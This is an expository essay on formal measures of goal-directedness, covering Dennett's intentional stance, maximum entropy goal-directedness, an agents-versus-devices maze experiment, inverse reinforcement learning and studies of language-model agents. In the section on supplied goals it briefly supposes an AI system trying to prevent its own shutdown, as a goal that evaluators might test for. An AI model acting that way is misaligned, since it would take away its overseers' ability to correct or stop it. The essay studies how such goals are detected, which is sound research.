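# Searching for an agent's goal without choosing the candidates by hand

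## How formal models turn behaviour into a claim about goals

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. People often judge it intuitively, as when they assume that a dog at a closed door wants to go out but a stone rolling downhill doesn't want anything. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to replace these judgements with a calculation that takes a system's behaviour and a proposed goal, and gives a number for how well the goal predicts the behaviour. This doesn't require looking for the goal inside the system.

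### The intentional stance

The idea behind the calculation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we work from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. From this stance, a chess computer leaves your knight alone because it knows that it would lose a rook by taking the knight, and it wants to keep the rook.

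In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett argued that any system for which the strategy gives many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense, "whatever its innards". One worry is that the strategy works on too many things. Dennett applied it to clams, thermostats and lightning (an electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes falls for a second-best one).

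One answer to the worry is to compare the intentional description of a behaviour with a mechanical one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this with a "device" description, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" description, which gives a function that the system optimises. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" fits on one line.

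### The mathematical stand-ins

To calculate anything, one needs a formal counterpart for each piece of Dennett's recipe.

A simple formal model represents the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The model represents the agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In richer models, such as the one in Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), the agent sees only noisy observations, and its policy depends on everything it has seen and done so far.

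A reward function represents the desire by assigning a number to each state or step. The utility of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, and the utility function assigns each course its utility. The literature uses "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. Orseau and colleagues, for example, call the per-step number a utility, and they also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Only comparisons between utilities matter. Levine recalls von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility. Under the theorem, the agent's utility function is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so payoffs of 1 and −1 express the same goal as payoffs of 2 and 0.

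Formal models treat belief in the least detail. The simpler ones assume that the system knows the MDP it is in, and the inferred goal can be wrong if it doesn't. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who assumed the drone's map was accurate would have to conclude that its goal is to put pizzas on highways. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot show which goal a system has, because many pairings of a world-model with a goal produce the same behaviour.

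Formal models represent rationality as a planner, a procedure that takes an MDP and a reward function and computes a policy for pursuing that reward. In a small MDP with a fixed number of steps, the planner can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each state given the best actions already found for later steps. If the planner allowed only perfect play, a single mistake by the system would reduce the probability that it pursues the goal to zero. The predicted policy therefore has to allow for errors, and researchers commonly do this in one of two ways.

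An epsilon-greedy policy takes a best action except in a share epsilon of cases, when it picks another action at random. (In the textbook form the random pick can land on the best action too. Orseau and colleagues ruled that out, because it let them average over all values of epsilon with an exact formula.)

A soft-optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value and β is the rationality parameter. The same backward pass as before computes the values, but it uses a softened maximum over the next step's actions, (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q), instead of the value of the best one. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. When β is positive, the policy makes large errors less often than small ones, and as β grows its probability concentrates on the best action. A negative β shifts probability towards the worst action.

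Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0. An epsilon-greedy policy with epsilon at 0.1 takes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so it is as likely to take the action worth 0 as the one worth 9. A soft-optimal policy with β = 1 takes them with probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003.

The argument for the soft-optimal form is based on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to predict the most random of all the policies that earn a given expected utility. Predicting a less random policy would assume something that the goal does not support. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proved in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that an MDP has exactly one such maximum-entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that this policy is soft-optimal.

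### Which goal, and how much of one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a system's behaviour to identify which goal the system pursues. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish this from measuring goal-directedness, which uses the same behaviour to assess the extent to which the system pursues a goal at all.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that there is a goal to find. Given the path of a rolling stone, an IRL method will return the reward function that fits it best, without testing whether that fit is good. Classical IRL also assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies as a weakness. Maximum-entropy versions relax this assumption by using a probabilistic model of behaviour.

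To answer either question, someone has to supply goals to try. A goal hypothesis is a reward function proposed as an explanation of what a system does, and a method's hypothesis class is the set of all goal hypotheses it can consider. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted, the researcher lists features of the situation and the algorithm finds a weight for each, so it can return only weighted sums of those features. To estimate the probability that a system is an agent, Orseau and colleagues take a set of goals, multiply each goal's prior weight by the probability of the observed actions given that goal, and add up the results. Neither method can find the true goal if that goal is outside its hypothesis class.

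One can avoid choosing a set of candidate goals by measuring how fully an agent uses its capabilities on a given task. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated how well each language model could do a task if it fully used its capabilities, and compared that with how well it did. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than chance, so a weak model can score 1 on a task that it solves badly. But the test only measures pursuit of the task that the researchers set, so a low score doesn't show whether the model was pursuing something else.

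### Scoring one goal: the mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define it for causal models in general, but the version for an MDP and a known utility function is enough to see how it works. Take the utility function U and compute its soft-optimal policy for every β. Measure how well each one predicts the system's actual policy π, by the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the actions π takes. Keep the best of these and subtract what a uniform guess would have scored:

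MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P(action | state; U, β) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum is over all decisions, and E is the average over the courses of events that π produces.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then makes one move. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. This mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

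A soft-optimal policy for that utility goes to the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). This equals 0.8 when β = log 2 (using natural logarithms), and no other β predicts the mouse better. The expected log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess scores log ½, or −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Overrating the mouse lowers the prediction's score. Predicting that it goes to the cheese 99% of the time would score about −0.93, which is worse than the uniform guess, because the mouse goes the other way in two trials out of ten.

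The paper labels the best-fitting policy with an expected utility of 0.8, but that is the probability of the +1 payoff. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Only the label is wrong; the β of log 2 and the score of 0.19 are correct for the mouse described.

MacDermott and colleagues read MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. With a MEG of 0.19, a single run favours the cheese hypothesis over the random policy by a factor of exp(0.19), or about 1.2, on average, which is very weak evidence. Over 24 independent runs, the factor typically grows to about 100.

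The score stays the same if someone multiplies the utility function by any number other than zero, or adds a constant. The search over β compensates for the multiplication, since doubling the payoffs and halving β gives the same policy. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always goes to the cheese would get a predictive score of −0.13 with payoffs of ±1 and −0.018 with payoffs of ±2, even though its behaviour is the same.

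Since the multiplier β may be negative, a mouse that runs *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, with β at −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. A high MEG therefore shows that the behaviour depends on the cheese, while the sign of β shows whether the mouse tends to get it or avoid it.

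MEG is lowest, at 0, for a uniformly random policy. Its upper bound is the logarithm of the number of actions, summed over the decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. For ten decisions among four moves, the upper bound is 13.9, so raw MEG scores from environments of different sizes are not directly comparable.

MEG is also zero for any utility function that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the same grid with no cheese in it. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so aimless wandering scores the same as a determined search. They object that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This objection seems too harsh, because zero is a sensible answer if read as "no evidence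 either way", and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of it.

High scores also need care, because MEG measures prediction only over the situations that the system's own policy leads it into. Rohin Shah, in the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two tic-tac-toe players. One searches through the game for the best move, and the other looks up every move in a giant table. They play identically, so any score that depends only on their games must be the same for both. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal, but the table-driven player loses to almost anyone. For Shah, the point of ascribing a goal is to predict what a system will do in new circumstances like these.

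The mouse example relied on a utility function that somebody wrote down, with +1 for the cheese. Dennett's rule for finding desires was to start from the familiar list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and require a special explanation for anything bizarre. That works for people, and fairly well for mice, because the interpreter already knows what such creatures tend to want. Nobody has a list like that for an unfamiliar program. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a whole class of utility functions by taking the highest score in the class, but someone still has to define the class, and a broad enough one will contain trivial goals that reward the system for whatever it does.

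Rajcic and Søgaard see a deeper problem. Measures of this kind assume that goals can be listed one by one, but it is hard to say where "eat the cheese" ends and "eat this piece of cheese" or "stave off hunger" begins. They conclude that the score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Even if they are right, one may still want the goal that fits best, which may not be among the few that somebody thought of. This raises the question of where the candidate goals come from.

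## What an experiment with hand-picked goals shows, and what it cannot show

Orseau and colleagues ran an experiment small enough to check by hand. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a maze that contains four stationary balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter can steer the triangle along any path. The calculation then tests whether the triangle looks more like an agent trying to reach one of the balloons or a device that only reacts to what is in front of it.

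### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Both descriptions take the form of a mixture, which gives a path the weighted average of the probabilities that many separate hypotheses give it.

The agent mixture has four members, one for each balloon. For each balloon, a planner works out the best moves from every cell, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 everywhere else. The hypothesis is then that the triangle follows an epsilon-greedy policy for that balloon, and the formula averages over every epsilon from 0 to 1. If each step has exactly one best move, and the triangle took it in k of its T moves, the result is

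P(moves | goal) = (1/3)^(T−k) × 1 / ((T+1) × C(T, k))

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T, and the 1/3 appears because a wrong move could have been any of the three other moves.

A device sees only the kind of cell that it faces (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and remembers only its own last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4^24 of them, or about 280 trillion. The formula doesn't need to go through them one at a time. In each context it averages over all the ways of dividing probability among the four moves. If the triangle met a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes

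3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n+3)!

and the device score is the product of these contributions.

The two formulas are easier to compare one move at a time. In a new context, the device formula gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The goal formula starts by giving the best move a probability of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 and then 3/4 as the triangle keeps choosing well. This estimate of the triangle's reliability applies everywhere in the maze, whereas the device formula starts again at 1/4 in each new context. A long path through varied surroundings therefore favours the agent description.

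Both mixtures start with a probability of one half, so the halves cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of "agent" becomes the agent score divided by the sum of the two scores.

### Six paths through the maze

The table shows the results for six paths. The two middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the moves. Lower is better, and each extra point means the assigned probability was about 2.7 times smaller. The last column is calculated from the middle two.

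| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 9 in a trillion |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
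| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

(For the wall-following path, the paper prints a value that would make the probability about 3 in 100 million. That doesn't match its own scores for the two mixtures, but the verdict is the same either way.)

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Its route still counts as agent-like, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The straight run to the magenta balloon is weaker evidence of agency, even though the triangle made no mistakes, because a device can also easily produce a short, direct path.

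The path on which the triangle changes balloons needed a switching prior, a mixture over all possible sequences of goals in which the triangle has a probability of 1/(t+1) of changing its goal at step t. Changes therefore become less likely as the run goes on. If the triangle never changes its goal, using this prior worsens the score by at most log(t+1) points, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. Without the switching prior, the agent mixture scored 92.14 on this path, against 64.49 for the devices, so the probability of "agent" would have been about one in a trillion. With it, the probability is almost 1. The triangle's moves are the same in both calculations, and the result changed because Orseau and colleagues added a hypothesis that was missing from the original list.

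Another weakness is that the calculation assumes the triangle is one of the listed agents or devices, so it cannot reject both. On the random path, it gives "device" a probability of 0.92. A uniform guess among four moves would score 100 × log 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture, but the final probability does not show this.

### What the design establishes

The experiment fairly compares the hypotheses it includes. Both mixtures have to predict the same moves, start from the same prior probability and allow for mistakes. Averaging also penalizes each mixture for its flexibility, so the mixture of 280 trillion devices doesn't automatically beat the mixture of four goals.

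The experimenter also knows the right answer, because they chose the path. If the test had classified running in circles as pursuing a balloon, or a direct run to the magenta balloon as a blind reaction, there would have been a mistake in the formulas or the code. A test on an unfamiliar system can't expose such mistakes, because nobody knows the right answer. Six paths are enough for a demonstration but don't give an error rate, and the people who designed the score also chose the paths.

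We can learn less from the experiment about agents and devices in general, because the researchers also chose the kind of device by hand. All 280 trillion devices on the list have the same narrow view. A triangle that crosses open ground by repeatedly going up twice and then right twice is entirely mechanical, but no device on the list can predict its path. After a move up into open space, the triangle goes up half the time and right half the time, and a device would need a slightly longer memory to predict which.

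It is also doubtful that the devices represent Dennett's physical stance, as the paper intends, since they don't simulate any physics. A rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" describes how a thing works, which is closer to the design stance, and the paper sets that stance aside in a footnote. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but it limits what one can conclude from a verdict of "device", which here means only that a short table of reactions predicts the moves better than four particular goals do.

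The agents are also narrow, because an epsilon-greedy policy makes every mistake equally likely, however serious. A club chess player who loses every game to a grandmaster is obviously trying to win, but his errors follow a pattern. He seldom leaves his queen where a pawn can take it, but he often misses a threat five moves deep. A model with uniform errors can't represent that difference, so it may underrate a system that pursues a goal with limited skill.

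### Leaving out the true goal

We can use the formulas to calculate what happens when the right goal isn't on the list. Suppose the triangle is travelling up a long corridor towards an orange balloon that the experimenter forgot to list. We record ten upward moves, each into an empty cell, so all ten fall into a single device context. Halfway along the corridor, a side passage leads to the four listed balloons. If the triangle's goal were any of those four, the first five moves would be right and the last five would be wrong. Assume also that each step has only one best move.

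Each of the four listed goals then gives the ten moves a probability of (1/3)^5 × 1/(11 × 252), or about 0.0000015, so their average is the same. The device mixture gives the moves a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or about 0.0035. The probability of "agent" is therefore about 0.0004.

Suppose we add the orange balloon as a fifth goal, with the same weight as the others. This goal predicts all ten moves correctly and gives them a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. Its one-fifth weight reduces that to 0.018, and the other four goals add almost nothing. The probability of "agent" becomes 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0035), or about 0.84.

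The same ten moves therefore come out as almost certainly mechanical or probably purposeful, depending on whether the list of goals includes the orange balloon. Collecting more data doesn't help. If we watch for twenty moves and the listed goals again agree with half of them, the probability of "agent" on the original list falls to about 8 in a billion. The calculation becomes more confident in the wrong answer because the extra moves count against the listed goals, and the agent hypothesis includes no other goal that they could support.

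A careful experimenter might notice that the listed goals fit badly. A uniform guess would give the ten moves a probability of about 0.000001, and the four goals together do hardly better. This check is worth making, but it can't distinguish a system with an unlisted goal from one with no goal. The devices fit well in either case, so nothing looks wrong.

The wall-following path may be an instance of this. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and they find that a simple reaction describes the path better. But avoiding walls was not among the candidate goals, and the agent score of 45.55 measures only how badly the balloon goals explain the path. Avoiding walls might have lost anyway, because any move into an open cell would satisfy that goal equally well, so it predicts very little. A goal of patrolling the edge of the maze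 would have been a much stronger rival.

The obvious remedy is a longer list, but under equal weights each added goal reduces the weight of the others. If the list has 1,000 goals, including the orange balloon, and the others predict almost nothing, the orange balloon gets a thousandth of the weight, and the probability of "agent" after ten moves is about 0.025. The triangle would have to continue in a straight line for about 75 moves before the two descriptions became equally probable. Evidence would build up faster on a path with more turns. Even so, a list of 1,000 goals could lower the probability of "agent" for the paper's straight run to the magenta balloon from 0.999 to about 0.79. Orseau and colleagues also sketch a version that weights every computable reward function by the length of its description, but they didn't run it.

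### Crediting the wrong goal

Leaving the true goal off the list can also produce high confidence in a wrong one. If the red balloon, which is on the list, is moved from the side passage to the corridor just beyond the orange one, all ten moves lead towards it as well. With the original four goals, the probability of "agent" then rises to about 0.87, and almost all of that probability goes to the red balloon. This is slightly higher than the 0.84 for the five-goal list that included the true goal, because the weight is split four ways instead of five. The triangle is correctly identified as an agent, but the inferred goal is wrong.

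If both balloons were on the list, they would be equally probable and the experimenter would see the ambiguity. This happens on the path where the triangle changes its goal. The paper tracks the probability of each balloon step by step, and between steps 3 and 19 the triangle seems to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, but the calculation can't tell which. (The text describes the triangle's first target as magenta in one place and blue in another. The step-by-step probabilities fit blue.) After the triangle turns back, the calculation settles on the green balloon only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor. If the list had included only one of the balloons that fitted the early moves, that balloon would have seemed to be the clear goal.

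A false goal of this kind leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. An observer who thinks the red balloon is the goal will predict all ten recorded moves correctly, but will then expect the triangle to continue past the orange balloon. To tell the two goals apart, someone has to think of the second goal and then arrange a situation in which the two require different moves.

Much of the success of a short list therefore comes from the person who wrote it. In the maze, the experimenter placed four coloured balloons on a plain background and then offered those four as the possible goals. This excluded, without any calculation, every goal based on an unmarked cell, a preferred distance from a wall, the order in which to visit the balloons or the number of turns along the way. The formulas work well for choosing among four options, but a person had already reduced an enormous number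 of possibilities to those four. A successful result doesn't show how much the formulas contributed. If a system's designer is absent, or the system acquired its goal in training, nobody can supply the list with the same authority.

### Language models and the goals in their prompts

With a language model, the experimenter can write the candidate goal into the prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this in a simulated world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts by writing short commands, one of which measures a block's height with a random error. The error's standard deviation is 10% of the block's height, and the instructions say that repeated measurements give a better idea of the true height.

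In the simplest task, the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the model gets the block heights and must divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In a harder version, the model must also build the towers, while the simulation replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with a passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version also withholds the block heights.

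The score for goal-directedness (GD) compares three averages:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of capabilities − random result)

In a hypothetical example, if random pairs of blocks made towers of 15 cm, the model's own towers averaged 17 cm and full use of its capabilities would give 18 cm, the score would be two thirds. The researchers had to estimate the result at full capability. For the two-block tower, they first asked each model only to determine the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. They ran 10,000 such simulations for each task and setting.

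The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of every task at three, four and five blocks. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that they couldn't rule it out. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built using the readings it had. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

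Long conversations can make models perform worse, so the researchers tested this explanation by giving the Gemini models the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ceiling.

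The ranking of the models was roughly the same across all four tasks, and it largely held in a separate test of whether a model rebuilds a tower after it collapses. This is decent evidence that the score measures something stable in the models, but it is less clear what. The paper points out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. A model that measures each block once gets the same low score whether it is half-hearted about building tall towers or fully committed to finishing quickly.

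The behavioural part of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* again uses mazes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and told it to reach the cell marked G in as few steps as possible. They used five grid sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. They then counted how many of the model's moves were part of an optimal route to G.

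On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7%. Wall density had a larger effect, with 100% of moves optimal on open grids and 66.6% in full mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't simply following a fixed bias such as drifting to the right. The lower scores in mazes don't show that reaching G was less of a goal for the model there, because it may just be worse at solving mazes. The study therefore also examined the model's internal activations.

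The most useful tests for present purposes are the ones with a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every one of 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves on this grid, but 75% of them led towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. (Its success rate was 71.4% there and 75.5% on a matching grid without the key, a difference of about four runs in a hundred, which is too small to mean much.)

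The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. This is plausible, but the prompt for these grids also explained how keys open doors and that the model must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. Those instructions may partly explain why the model moves towards the key. In either case, the tests detected an influence other than the stated goal, which a simple count of optimal moves would have recorded as error. The tests could detect it because someone suspected that keys might attract the model, chose the key by hand as a second candidate, put one in the maze and counted the moves towards it.

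### When one goal is enough

The best defence of supplied goals is that an evaluator often has one specific worry. Someone who wants to know whether a system will try to prevent its own shutdown doesn't need to list its other possible goals. They can state that one goal precisely, build situations in which pursuing it would require distinctive actions, and see whether the system takes them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* argues similarly for studying the goal given in the prompt. People and animals also trade their explicit goals off against background ones such as saving energy, but it is still useful to know how hard they work at the explicit ones.

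The corridor example supports this defence, because it shows that a specific suspicion formed before looking at the data needs much less evidence than an open search. After the ten moves, the probability of "agent" is about 0.96 if the orange balloon is the only goal on the list, 0.84 if it is one of five, and 0.025 if it is one of 1,000.

Choosing the goal by hand also makes a negative result easier to interpret. If the system had a clear opportunity to act on the suspected goal and was capable of taking it but didn't, that is evidence that it doesn't pursue that goal under those conditions. It isn't evidence that the system has no goal, or that its goal is harmless. Interpreting a positive result still requires situations in which the suspected goal and the alternatives would lead to different actions, as with the red and orange balloons. These limits are acceptable for many practical questions.

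They are harder to accept when a system may have a goal nobody has thought of. No specific suspicion can guide that search, so the list of candidates has to grow. The calculation with 1,000 goals assumed that the additional goals predicted almost nothing, in which case they only lower the true goal's probability. But a list of every possible reward function also contains trivial goals that predict the ten moves perfectly.

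## Keeping out goals that fit any behaviour

A trivial goal pays a system for doing whatever it does. If the system follows a deterministic policy π, which always takes the same action in the same state, anyone can write such a goal down:

R(state, action) = 1 if π takes that action in that state, and 0 otherwise

A system that maximises this reward will behave exactly as π does, because any other action earns less. Every deterministic policy has a reward function like this, so a search over all reward functions will find a goal that perfectly fits the behaviour of anything, even a falling stone.

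Adding one trivial goal is enough to reverse a result in the balloon maze. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, Orseau and colleagues' test gave "agent" a probability of about 4 in a billion. Suppose we add a fifth goal to the four balloons, one that rewards exactly those 25 moves. Under this goal, the moves have a probability of 1/26. Even with the goal weighted at one fifth, the agent score improves from 37.5 to 4.9, against 18.0 for the devices, and the probability of "device" falls to about 2 in a million.

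This looks like cheating, since we wrote the fifth goal after seeing the path. A fairer list would include a trivial goal for every path the triangle could have taken, which means 4^100 goals for the path of 100 random moves. Each goal favours its own path to the same degree, so their average gives the observed moves the same probability as a uniform guess. This removes the unfair advantage but still produces a strange result. The uniform guess scores 138.6 on the random path and the devices score 141.6, so with only these goals on the list, the probability that the random triangle is an "agent" would be 0.95.

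A search that keeps only the best goal lacks even this protection. MEG over a class of goals works this way, so if the class contains every reward on actions, all deterministic policies reach the upper bound. A reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability also exactly fits a system that acts partly at random, so the system's score shows only how predictable it is. For example, a mouse that goes left with probability 0.8, wherever the cheese is, has a MEG of 0.19 for the goal of going left. The mouse that went towards the cheese with probability 0.8 had the same score for the goal of getting it.

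### The zero reward

Researchers noticed a related problem at the very start of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let V be the list of values, where the value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. That value equals the reward in the state plus the expected value of the next state, shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (This is the Bellman equation.) If P₁ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the system's own policy, then

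V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better next states. Writing Pₐ for the table of probabilities under some other action a, the condition is

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

and it has to hold in every state.

Suppose a cat can stay where it is or cross between a kitchen and a hall, and it always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall satisfy it, but so do 0 and −5, 3 and 3, or 0 and 0. Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies the condition in every environment, because every policy is then optimal and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.

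We could require the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one. That excludes the zero reward, but the summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. For the cat, a reward of 0.000001 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall would meet this requirement.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the cat gets 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a penalty on the size of the rewards, which tends to leave most of them at zero (a rough stand-in for simplicity). In an environment with n states and k actions, the number of samples its method needs grows as n² log(nk). That number is manageable, but the method guarantees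 only that the reward satisfies the optimality condition, not that the system pursues that reward.

Methods that score a goal by how well it predicts behaviour rule out the zero reward. Its soft-optimal policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so its MEG is zero. These methods don't rule out trivial goals, which reward the agent for doing exactly what it does, because such goals predict the behaviour perfectly. Picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others doesn't rule them out either, since a trivial goal immediately penalises every departure from the policy.

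### Restricting what a goal can be about

One remedy is to forbid rewards that depend on the system's actions. MacDermott and colleagues do this by letting the researcher choose target variables, the features of the world that a goal may refer to. The score MEG_T(D), for decisions D and target variables T, is the highest MEG that any utility function over T achieves.

In the mouse example, suppose T records only whether the mouse gets the cheese. There are infinitely many possible utilities for the two outcomes, but shifting or rescaling them makes no difference, so only three cases remain: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. The mouse that drifts left gets the cheese half the time, and none of these preferences predicts its moves better than chance. Its score is now zero, while the mouse that heads for the cheese still scores 0.19.

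The target variables T must include something the decisions can affect, or every system scores zero. They can also include things the decisions don't affect. Suppose a robot fetches whichever block it is told to, red or blue, and the two instructions are equally common. If T contains only the colour of the block it brings, the robot seems to have no preference and scores zero. If T also contains the instruction, the robot scores log 2, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

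A language model's actions are the words it writes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very informative. A model that always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word) follows a deterministic policy, so some utility function over texts predicts every choice it makes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would get the highest possible score, 10.8 per token, even if it only repeated "the". It would be more useful to measure goal-directedness with respect to something the text affects, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

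If rewards in the maze depend only on which cell the triangle is in, and not on its actions, no reward can make running in circles the only optimal behaviour. On a ring of cells where the triangle could also turn back, Ng and Russell's condition would require the next cell to be worth more than the previous one, whichever cell the triangle is in. The value would then rise each time we moved two cells forward around the ring. But we would eventually return to the starting cell, which can't be worth more than itself.

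The protection disappears if a reward can also depend on time. A reward for being in one cell at step 1, another at step 2, and so on specifies a complete path, and in a maze the path reveals the moves. Trivial goals then come back, expressed as places instead of actions. Anyone who chooses target variables therefore has to check whether those variables record what the system did.

### Looking for evidence close to the decision

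Target variables also have a practical difficulty. If a system is working towards something that will happen in a year, we would rather not wait a year to find out. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this. Suppose that a set of variables S screens off the decisions D from the later variables T, which means that once we know S, learning T tells us nothing more about D. Then

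MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

so the system looks at least as goal-directed towards S as it does towards T.

The reasoning, roughly, is that any utility function over T can be turned into one over S by giving each outcome of S the average utility that T has when S turns out that way. A policy earns the same expected utility under both functions, so both predict the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse smells which direction the cheese is in, moves, smells again and moves again. The final positions of the mouse and the cheese fully determine its reward, so the mouse must seem at least as goal-directed towards those positions as towards the reward. The paper calls these goals pseudo-terminal, because the system wants S only as a means to T but behaves as if it wanted S for its own sake.

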